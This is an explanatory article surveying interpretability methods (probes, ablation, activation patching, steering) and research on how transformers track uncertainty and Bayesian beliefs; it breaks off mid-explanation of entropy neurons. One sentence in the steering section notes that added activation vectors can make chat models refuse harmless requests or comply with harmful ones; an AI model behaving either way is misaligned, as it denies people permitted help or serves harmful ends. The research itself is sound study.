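# Uncertainty and Algorithms Inside Transformers, and When Deliberate Reasoning Emerges

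## What it takes to show that a transformer represents something

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. Their developers train them by adjusting billions of numerical weights until the predictions improve, but nobody specifies in advance what the network should compute along the way. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained model to try to work out what it computes. They have often found information about how likely the model's answer is to be right, and partial results of a calculation that never appear in the text. These findings bear on whether and when language models reason, but they are easy to overstate because a flexible enough method can find almost anything in a long list of numbers.

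### How a transformer computes a prediction

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token to a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and adds information about the token's position. The resulting vector starts the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position, either in the residual stream or inside a part that adds to it.

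The network consists of layers, each with an attention module and a feedforward block (also called an MLP). If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then a standard layer makes two additions, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

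The formula leaves out some steps that rescale the vector. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a "query" vector at the current position, compares it with "key" vectors at that position and earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to 1. It then adds a weighted average of "value" vectors from those positions to the stream. For example, the position of "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. The feedforward block works on each position separately, multiplying the vector by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function and multiplying by a second matrix. Because both parts only add to the stream, the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of the layers' contributions, and researchers can examine what any one component added.

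After the last layer $L$, a final matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, which gives the output distribution. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with LN for a rescaling step:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

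A forward pass is one run through all the layers. Because the number of layers is fixed, a forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps in which each depends on the result of the one before. A problem's serial depth is the number of such steps it requires. To write more than one token, the model adds its chosen token to the text and runs again. A chain of thought, the text a model writes between the question and its final answer, therefore gives the model extra forward passes, which some problems appear to require.

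### Measuring uncertainty

The output distribution already contains a kind of uncertainty, which entropy measures in bits as $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, about 0.47 bits when two tokens split it 90/10, and 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely. But entropy over the next token is only a rough guide to doubt about a fact. A model that would always name Paris may still divide its probability between "Paris", "The" and "It", because each can begin a sentence that gives the same answer.

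Calibration and AUROC measure different qualities of a confidence score. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a right answer) has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the AUROC. A model that reports 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. For some artificial tasks, researchers can also calculate the exact probability that an ideal predictor would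 assign, which gives a much stricter standard than either measure.

### Reading information out with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the model's answer is right. The model's own weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

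where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a direction with one weight for each coordinate of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ comes out high on examples with the property and low on the rest. If the probe then does well on fresh examples, the property is decodable from the activation.

That is a weaker result than it sounds. Imagine a tiny model that reads a two-digit number and answers "even" or "odd". (All the numbers in this example are made up.) Its last activation has two coordinates, $h = (u, s)$. The coordinate $u$ is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones; $s$ is +1 for numbers of 50 or more and −1 for smaller ones, a leftover from processing the tens digit. The output stage computes

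$$\text{logit(even)} - \text{logit(odd)} = 4u + 0s$$

so the model gives "even" a probability of sigmoid(4), or 0.98, when the number is 84. Now train a probe for "50 or more". With $w = (0, 3)$ and $b = 0$ it outputs 0.95 for every large number and 0.05 for every small one, which makes it right every time. But set $s$ to zero and the model's answers do not change at all, while the probe drops to 0.5 on everything. The model carries the size of the number and never uses it.

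*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models trained on tasks that either did or did not depend on a grammatical property, such as verb tense or subject number. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

A high score may even reflect the probe more than the model. If an activation preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough classifier can learn any function of the input from it, including functions that the model never computed. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model that is not a transformer, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They also built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can only succeed by recognising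 each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes have almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the larger one could have reached nearly all of its score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

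*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the method gives each word a fixed label, which makes it an odd comparison with language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that the method suits properties of single words and has no obvious extension to whole sentences. Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict which activations from a chain of thought would succeed when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes still beat it, by an average of 0.28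 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another.

Belinkov's survey also recommends simpler baselines, especially a probe trained on the same network with random weights. Random networks preserve much of the information in their input, and probes can read it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis found "brain regions" that predicted social emotion. The paper argues that probing, and even some causal methods, produce equally plausible explanations for untrained networks.

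A probe's failure to find a property is no more conclusive than its success. A linear probe can miss a property that the network stores in a nonlinear form, and researchers only test for properties they have thought of.

### Changing activations to see what follows

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers alter that information inside the model. The information is causally used if the output then changes in the predicted way.

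The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component or direction, for instance by replacing its values with zeros or with their average. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) combines ablation with probing: find the direction $w$ from which a probe reads a property, delete that direction from the activation, and let the model continue. For a single direction the edit is

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

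How easily a probe could read a property turned out to be a poor guide to how much the model's predictions suffered without it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. Their probe read the truth of factual statements from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, while the model was under instructions to answer falsely. They split the activations into thousands of smaller features and ranked these by how closely they lined up with the probe, then by how strongly the model's "True" or "False" answer responded to them. The top 16 features on each list had only 2 in common. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for random features.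 When they ranked features on half of the data and ablated them on the other half, the difference narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so it is a difference of degree, at least for this probe and this model.

Ablating an activation disturbs all the different information it carries. Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces the activation with one from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. The two sentences share their language and grammar, so patching components that deal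 only with those has no effect. Patching from the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate activations that carry information about the language.

Patching good activations into a bad run tests what is sufficient for the behaviour, while patching bad activations into a good run tests what is necessary. If the model needs both component A and component B to produce an answer, restoring A alone in a bad run achieves nothing, but corrupting A alone in a good run breaks the answer. If either component is enough, restoring A fixes the answer, but corrupting A has no visible effect because B still produces it. Such redundancy is common in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads that become active when researchers disable the usual ones, and cite work in which they compensated for about 70% of the loss. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore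 weak evidence that the model does not use the information.

Barez and colleagues suggest scoring necessity and sufficiency. The necessity score is the share of performance lost to ablation, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 30% gives 1 − 30/90, or 0.67. The sufficiency score is the share that remains when everything except the chosen components is set to neutral values. They recommend comparing both scores with those for random components of the same size, and checking whether unrelated behaviours also get worse.

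Patching can also show an effect where the model normally has none. This can happen when researchers patch a single direction within an activation. Suppose the even-or-odd model has a third coordinate, $d$, which is zero for every number it ever reads, and the output stage computes $4u + 8d$. The activation for 13 is (−1, −1, 0) and for 83 it is (−1, +1, 0). Both numbers are odd, so swapping the whole activation doesn't change the output. But suppose researchers patch only along the direction (0, 1, 1), which separates large numbers from small ones. Moving 13 to the value that 83 has along this direction turns its activation into (−1, 0, 1). The output becomes −4 + 8 = 4, and the model answers "even" with 98% probability. The answer changed because the patch made $d$ nonzero, which no real input does, so the result doesn't show that the model normally uses a number's size to decide whether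 it is even.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion and tests for it by patching only the part of the direction that can affect the output. In the toy model that part is $d$, which is zero for both numbers, so the effect disappears. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recommends comparing the result with that of patching the whole activation. It cites a case where patching one direction reduced the difference between two logits by 46.7%, while patching the whole feedforward block scored −8% on the same measure. Other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

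Steering makes a behaviour more or less likely by adding a vector $v$ to an activation $h$, giving $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation on examples that show the behaviour minus the average on examples that do not. Such vectors can make chat models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the output, but it does not show that the model relies on that direction without the intervention. A vector that works on one set of prompts may also fail on another.

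### Three questions to ask of each case

Claims that a transformer represents something involve three questions, which can have different answers: whether the information can be decoded from the model's activations, whether the model causally uses it, and whether the mechanism generalises beyond the range of its training examples. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many published claims go wrong by answering one question with evidence for another. In their example, if a probe predicts from an activation whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable there. If changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, then the activation has a causal effect on refusal for the prompts tested. Neither result shows that this is the only mechanism of refusal, or that it will operate on a new kind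 of prompt.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this is required for a model to represent something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria from the philosopher Harding, on which a model represents a property only if it uses the information for its task and the activation could in principle misrepresent the property. The paper rejects the second condition, arguing that the possibility of error explains nothing by itself. The first condition, use, matters most for the experiments.

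Testing generalisation requires both an intervention and new inputs. Suppose the even-or-odd model sets $u$ by looking up each number in a memorised table of the ninety two-digit numbers. Then $u$ is decodable, and patching it flips the answer every time, but the model has no basis for classifying 347, which is not in the table. A model that sets $u$ from the last digit alone would handle numbers of any length, but the experiments on two-digit numbers can't distinguish it from the first model.

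### Algorithms, heuristics and deliberate reasoning

Here, an algorithm is a single procedure that uses the same steps to give the right output for every input in a stated range. Checking the last digit is an algorithm for telling even numbers from odd ones. The range matters because a memorised table covering two-digit numbers is a trivial algorithm for those numbers but not for whole numbers in general. A heuristic is a rule that helps on some inputs but does not determine the answer by itself, such as "the product of two large numbers is large" for multiplication. A model could combine dozens of such rules and nearly always be right.

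Deliberate reasoning is harder to define. A workable definition is producing intermediate results that later steps use, with as many steps as the problem needs. To compute 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. If someone changes 340 to 350 in the text and the model goes on to answer 418, then it was using the intermediate result. If it still answers 408, it may not have been using the written step, or it may have corrected the error, which takes further experiments to rule out. The same test applies to intermediate results that exist only in activations, except that the experimenter patches the activations instead of editing the text. Requiring as many steps as the problem needs excludes a procedure that always takes two steps and fails on problems that need three. The definition does not address consciousness, and it does not require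 each step to be an algorithm, since a person can reason step by step and rely on rules of thumb at every step.

### Three senses of "when"

The question of when reasoning emerges can be about training, about the course of a single answer, or about the kind of problem.

Abilities can appear suddenly during training. Small networks that learn modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) can fit all their training examples early, stay near chance on new ones for a long time, and then improve sharply, a pattern known as grokking. Analyses of such networks, which Barez and colleagues review, show that the general mechanism grows gradually throughout the flat period before the improvement. The choice of measure can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability 0.5, the whole answer is right about 0.1% of the time. This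 rises to 35% at 0.9 per digit and 90% at 0.99. This kind of scoring explains some reported cases of emergence. In others, the jump also shows up in smooth measures and in the network's internals, so scoring alone does not explain it.

Within a single answer, the model's conclusion might become fixed before the first word of the chain of thought, or only at the last step. A probe that predicts the final answer early on shows that the answer is decodable by then, but the later steps could still change it. To find out when the conclusion becomes fixed, researchers also need to cut or alter those steps and see whether the answer changes.

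Not every problem calls for reasoning. A model can recall the answer to 2 + 3 without any intermediate result. Following twenty instructions, each acting on the result of the one before, has a serial depth of twenty unless a shortcut exists. The same model may well answer the first problem from memory and work through the second in steps, so whether a model reasons can depend on the problem.

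## Small transformers that compute exact probabilities

Nobody knows the correct probability of the next word in a news article, so researchers can only compare a language model's confidence with how often it is right. Aggarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, avoid this problem by training small transformers on artificial puzzles for which a formula gives the correct probability of every answer at every step. They call these puzzles Bayesian wind tunnels. The networks have about 2.7 million weights, whereas even a small language model has hundreds of millions.

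"Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, a method for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's earlier probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the new observation, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. Aggarwal and colleagues claim that their transformers reach the right probabilities and that they do so through a recognisable version of this calculation. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

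### Why training favours Bayesian predictions

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one prediction is $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, and 0.25 gives 2 bits. Suppose that after a certain context the next symbol is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A network that gives A a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.10 bits, because its loss is so high when B appears. Giving A a probability of 0.5 lowers the average to 1 bit, and giving it 0.7, the true frequency, lowers the average to 0.88 bits, the minimum possible.

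In general, if $p$ is the true distribution after context $c$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y\mid c)\log_2 q(y\mid c) = H(p) + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the network. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero only when they are identical. In a wind tunnel, each sequence follows a randomly chosen hidden rule $\theta$, so the true probabilities for a query $x$ are

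$$p(y\mid x,c)=\sum_\theta p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid c)$$

This is the average of every possible rule's prediction, weighted by each rule's posterior probability. Minimising cross-entropy therefore favours the Bayesian answer, even though Bayes' rule isn't built into the training. But the theorem describes an ideal predictor with unlimited data and capacity, so it doesn't establish whether a particular network reaches that answer, or by what steps.

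### Eliminating candidates

The first wind tunnel uses bijections, one-to-one mappings of 20 symbols onto themselves, like a substitution cipher. Each sequence uses a new random mapping. The network receives input–output pairs one at a time and must predict the output for each new input. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible mappings, far too many to memorise.

At position $k$, the earlier pairs have used up $k-1$ outputs. The others are equally likely, so the correct entropy is

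$$H(k)=\log_2(20-k+1)$$

The entropy starts at 4.32 bits and falls to 4.25 after the first pair. The first ten pairs together remove exactly one bit, since they halve the number of candidates from 20 to 10. The steps then get larger. With four, three and two candidates left, the entropy is 2, 1.58 and 1 bit. Only the step from two candidates to one removes a full bit. Aggarwal and colleagues wrongly remark that every pair reduces the entropy by one bit, but their formula and the comparisons that use it are correct.

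On 2,000 new mappings, the transformer's entropy differed from the correct value by an average of $3 \times 10^{-3}$ bits, about 4% of the smallest step. A network that spread its probability over ten wrong symbols would have the same entropy as one that spread it over the ten right ones, so Aggarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions and found less than 3% of the probability in the wrong place.

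The puzzle has many possible mappings, but a simple algorithm can solve it. Because inputs do not repeat, the correct prediction depends only on which outputs have already appeared. The network can ignore the inputs, rule out the used outputs and divide the probability equally among the rest.

### Tracking a hidden state

The second, more demanding wind tunnel uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. Suppose a machine has two states, A and B. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. It then emits $x$ with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits $y$. An observer who starts with even odds and sees $x$ should give A a probability of 0.73. Before the next symbol, the chance of a switch lowers this to 0.68, and a second $x$ raises it to 0.85.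 If $y$ comes next, it drops to 0.50. The entropy of the observer's belief about the state starts at 1 bit, falls to 0.85 and then 0.61 after the two $x$ symbols, and returns to 1 after the $y$.

This procedure is the forward algorithm. Let $b_t(i)$ be the probability of state $i$ after $t$ symbols, $T_{ji}$ the chance of moving from state $j$ to state $i$, and $E_i(o)$ the chance that state $i$ emits symbol $o$. Then

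$$b_t(i)=\frac{1}{Z_t}\Big[\sum_j b_{t-1}(j)\,T_{ji}\Big]\,E_i(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the latest symbol and dividing by $Z_t$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each belief depends on the one before. In the wind tunnel there are five states and five symbols, with new random probabilities for every sequence, which a header at the start encodes. The network's task is to give the probability of each hidden state.

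Aggarwal and colleagues trained on sequences of 20 symbols. The average entropy error was $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ bits at that length, $1.25 \times 10^{-2}$ at 30 symbols and $2.88 \times 10^{-2}$ at 50. These errors are all small compared with 2.32 bits, the maximum entropy for five states. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the error grows smoothly, with no abrupt change at 20 symbols, and take this as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position.

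The averages suggest instead that the error rises sharply just past the 20-step training limit and slowly after that. Later symbols cannot affect a transformer's earlier predictions, so the error over the first 20 steps should stay near $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ however long the sequence is. If the test sequences are otherwise comparable, the average for length 30 implies an error of about 0.037 bits on steps 21 to 30, roughly 500 times higher, and the average for length 50 implies about 0.053 bits on steps 31 to 50. One likely cause is that the network learns a separate vector for each position, and the vectors for later positions are never trained. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the error to accumulated numerical drift, but recursive updating tends to shrink old errors. In the two-state example, each transition reduces the difference between any two beliefs by a fifth.

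Nor can the network literally apply the formula 20 times in a row at one update per layer, because it has nine layers. It has to combine several observations at once, or neglect old ones. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found the former in transformers trained on a simpler family of hidden Markov models. The attention heads carried out a partial, parallel form of Bayesian updating, and equations adjusted for the limits of attention predicted its details. (The limits on serial computation come up again with chains of thought.)

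Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a variant with no attention in the top two layers. Its error was $1.57 \times 10^{-3}$ bits at length 20, but 0.56 bits at length 30 and 1.79 bits at length 50. A transformer can also behave systematically on long inputs without doing the correct calculation. *Universal priors* (2026) describes a transformer pretrained on a different problem, estimating many unknown quantities from noisy data. On inputs longer than those in training, it behaved like Bayesian inference with the likelihood raised to some power, which changes the weight given to the evidence.

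### Which architectures succeed

Aggarwal and colleagues gave the same puzzles to three other kinds of network. Mamba and the older LSTM read a sequence while updating a fixed-size memory. The input has more effect on what the memory keeps in Mamba than in the LSTM. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) receives the whole context at once and has neither attention nor memory. A third task, associative recall, tested whether a network could find the partner of a given cue among 64 stored pairs.

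| Network | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden Markov error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

In the bijection puzzle, the list of used outputs only grows, and the LSTM maintained it as well as the transformer did. The LSTM failed when it had to revise a belief at every step or retrieve an item by its content. So success on the bijection puzzle does not show that a network can do Bayesian inference in general.

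Other comparisons in the table are less reliable. The transformer's hidden Markov error in the table is about 650 times the $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ of the main experiment. Aggarwal and colleagues explain that the main experiment used a transformer optimised for the task, although the two are almost the same size. Mamba's error is lower than that of one of these transformers and much higher than that of the other. A network that ignored the context and gave all 20 symbols equal probability would have an average bijection error of about 1.1 bits. The MLP's error of 1.85 bits is higher, which suggests a problem with the training or the baseline and is weak evidence about whether attention is necessary.

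### The proposed mechanism

Aggarwal and colleagues propose that the transformer works in three stages. The first layer assigns each candidate its own direction, the middle layers eliminate candidates that conflict with the evidence, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise. Throughout, attention retrieves the relevant information while the feedforward blocks do most of the arithmetic.

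In the first layer, the key vectors for different symbols were closer to perpendicular than random vectors, with an average overlap of 0.052 compared with 0.082. In deeper layers, queries increasingly lined up with the keys of the remaining candidates. In the last layers, attention outputs fell along a curve ordered by entropy. Between training steps 100,000 and 150,000, this curve spread out and predictions for late positions improved, while the attention patterns barely changed.

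Ablation supports part of this account. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. But this doesn't show that every layer is needed for elimination, because removing a layer would also do damage if it only passed on a signal that later layers depend on. The entropy curve is also hard to interpret, because the correct entropy in the bijection puzzle depends only on the position in the sequence, so ordering the curve by entropy also orders it by position. Separating the two would require sequences in which the same position can have different entropies, as in the hidden Markov task.

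### Beliefs with a shape

Experiments beginning with *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) better show what the internal geometry can add to knowing that the outputs are right, because they look for information that the next prediction does not need. The transformers learned only to predict the next symbol and never received hidden states as training targets.

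A belief about three hidden states consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete uncertainty. Every new symbol moves the point. For a process called Mess3, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded its 64-dimensional final residual stream for every possible input. They used linear regression to predict the three ideal probabilities from each activation, and the predicted points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which activation, the points collapsed to the centre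 of the triangle, so the fractal was not just an artifact of the regression.

For Mess3, however, the belief follows directly from the correct next-symbol probabilities, so any network with good outputs already contains that information. The stronger test used a process that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but an observer must remember it to predict the third. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give identical next-symbol predictions.

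The transformer kept them apart. Shai and colleagues compared distances between its internal belief states with distances between the ideal ones and got an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Comparing the internal distances with distances between next-symbol predictions gave only 0.31. Training indirectly rewards keeping information beyond what the next prediction needs, because it helps with later symbols, but a transformer can always look back at the earlier symbols instead. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves this task perfectly without any linear map of the beliefs. Correct outputs therefore don't guarantee this geometry, though training tends to produce it.

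They could read these beliefs only from all the layers together, since no single layer contained the full pattern. They did not test whether the network uses the geometry to update its beliefs.

### Changing a belief inside the network

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, tested whether transformers use belief states causally. They trained transformers on sequences from two agents, each of which has hidden states and responds to the other's actions. An ideal observer can track each agent separately, which takes fewer dimensions than tracking every combination of their states. With three states per agent and two possible actions, for example, separate tracking takes 7 dimensions and joint tracking takes 17. The transformers tracked the agents separately, and linear regression recovered both agents' belief states with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992.

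The experimenters then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The output moved about 98% of the way to the prediction Bayes' rule gives for the new combination. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave predictions in between. This is strong evidence that the model uses these beliefs to compute its output, because the intervention had the specific effect the theory predicts. The intervention did not work for every process they tried.

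Large language models seem to do something similar with patterns that first appear in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them new. Linear probes recovered the ideal belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Setting the part of the activation that the probes read to an appropriate belief left predictions about as accurate as before, while setting it to an unrelated belief made them much worse.

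But the models' outputs were typically only as accurate as a rule that uses just the last three to five symbols. For most combinations of model and process, small readouts trained on the activations predicted the next symbol better than the model's own output did, so the model contained more information about the hidden state than it used.

Evidence from ordinary text is more limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief-like triangles, and their higher-dimensional equivalents, among a language model's features. Steering along most of the candidates worked no better than steering along control shapes, and only one candidate had both a positive steering result and a clear predictive advantage. Some of these shapes may also be curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that a model's beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution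 lie on curved surfaces, and that steering in a straight line to change one of them can change the other.

### When training misses the optimum

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) found that networks with enough capacity and data do not always learn Bayesian prediction, so the training objective does not make it inevitable. The paper's puzzles add uncertainty about the type of rule. In one, a mapping of 16 symbols is equally likely to be an arbitrary bijection or a rotation, which adds a fixed number to every input and wraps around at 16. Two input-output pairs that fit the same rotation raise the probability of a rotation to 94%, because an arbitrary bijection would match the second pair by chance only 1 time in 15. A third matching pair raises it to 99.5%.

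When the tokens were ordinary numbers, a small transformer came within 0.12 bits of the correct entropy, and a larger one came within 0.008. When Dalal and colleagues randomly relabelled the symbols for each sequence and gave their order in a header, the error was 1.28 bits. Increasing the model from 2.8 million weights to 316 million reduced the error only to 1.17 bits. The networks still learned to rule out outputs that had already been used. A network trained only to decode the header reached 100% accuracy, but one that had to decode it and then add reached 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

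Relabelling did not hurt accuracy when the rule involved no arithmetic. In an involution, if $a$ maps to $b$ then $b$ maps to $a$, which a network can check by finding an earlier match. The error on relabelled involutions was 0.009 bits. Bayes' rule gives the optimum in all these cases, so the theorem cannot explain why training reaches it in some and not in others. Where training fell short, the networks kept using a simpler rule that would have been correct if every mapping were arbitrary.

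### The entropy axis in language models

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for the entropy-ordered curve in nine language models. They took the value vectors from the last layer's attention and found the direction along which these varied most. On mixed prompts, the absolute correlation between position along this direction and next-token entropy was 0.32 in Pythia-410M, 0.34 in Phi-2 and 0.59 in Llama-3.2-1B. On mathematical prompts, it fell to 0.14 in Pythia-410M and 0.16 in Phi-2. Most of these correlations are modest, and the pattern is much less clean than the curve in the small networks.

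In a second test, the researchers put up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", in the prompt so that they could calculate an ideal posterior. As examples accumulated, activations moved along the axis in four of the five models. The exception was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose attention compresses keys and values heavily. In the other four, shuffling the labels largely removed the movement.

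The researchers then removed the axis from Pythia-410M. Removing it from one layer at a time reduced its correlation with entropy from about 0.3 to nearly zero, but calibration on the labelling task changed only modestly, and no more consistently than when they removed random directions. Removing it from five layers at once reduced that correlation from 0.27 to 0.07, but changed the calibration error and the correlation with the ideal posterior by less than 1%. Removing random directions from the same five layers slightly improved calibration.

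The correlation disappears almost automatically, because the edit deletes the quantity that the researchers then correlate with entropy. The more important result is behavioural. Pythia-410M's entropy can be decoded along this axis, but its predictions on this task do not depend on the axis, so Agarwal and colleagues call it a trace of the inference. The model could still use uncertainty, since the axis is one direction among about a thousand, and other directions or layers may contain the same information.

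One reason to expect this result is that a network can predict well without using a separate measure of its uncertainty. Prediction requires the belief itself, which entropy only summarises. In the bijection puzzle, the entropy is 2 bits when four candidates remain, but that number doesn't identify which four. When Ehrlich and colleagues changed the belief about an agent's state, the predictions changed to match.

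### Doubt about the task and doubt about the answer

Agarwal and colleagues state that "Bayesian inference" in their papers refers to uncertainty about hidden features of the task, such as the current state of a Markov process. The evidence does not fully determine these features. When seven candidates remain in the bijection puzzle, for example, even a perfect reasoner has a one-in-seven chance of being right.

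A model's uncertainty about whether its own answer is correct is different, because it also depends on how well the model has used the evidence. In the relabelled rotation puzzle, three pairs are nearly enough to determine the answer, yet the network still spreads its probability over the unused symbols. Its entropy is high because it failed to do the calculation. A model can also make the opposite error and put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer.

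When a network has mastered a wind tunnel, the two kinds of uncertainty coincide, because its probabilities are exactly those that the evidence supports. They differ on a question like 17 × 24. The problem contains everything needed to answer it, so any remaining doubt is about whether the model has calculated correctly. Probes for a language model's correctness are used to detect this second kind of doubt.

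## Confidence inside language models and whether they act on it

A language model's confidence in an answer, the spread of its next-token distribution and the chance that the answer is right are three separate quantities. A model can spread its probability over several possible first words and still be sure of its answer. It can also be sure and wrong, because whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as the model. If someone asks which planet has the most known moons, a model trained mostly on older text could be confident that the answer is Jupiter, which held the record until astronomers found more moons around Saturn.

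Much of the later work follows *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also asked models whether their own answers were true, and used the probability of "True" as a confidence score. They then trained models to predict, before writing any answer, whether they would get a question right. This estimate, called P(IK) for "I know", rose when the prompt included a relevant document. It partly generalized to new kinds of question, but was less well calibrated on them.

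### Neurons that adjust the spread

A model can change the spread of its output without changing which token it favours. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied entropy neurons, a small set of units in the last feedforward block. Most units there raise the scores of some tokens and lower others. An entropy neuron instead writes along a direction $n$ that the final matrix $W_U$ almost ignores, so $W_U n \approx 0$. It acts through the rescaling step before $W_U$, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. In simplified form, if $h$ is the rest of the stream, $d$ is its number of coordinates and $a$ is the neuron's activity,

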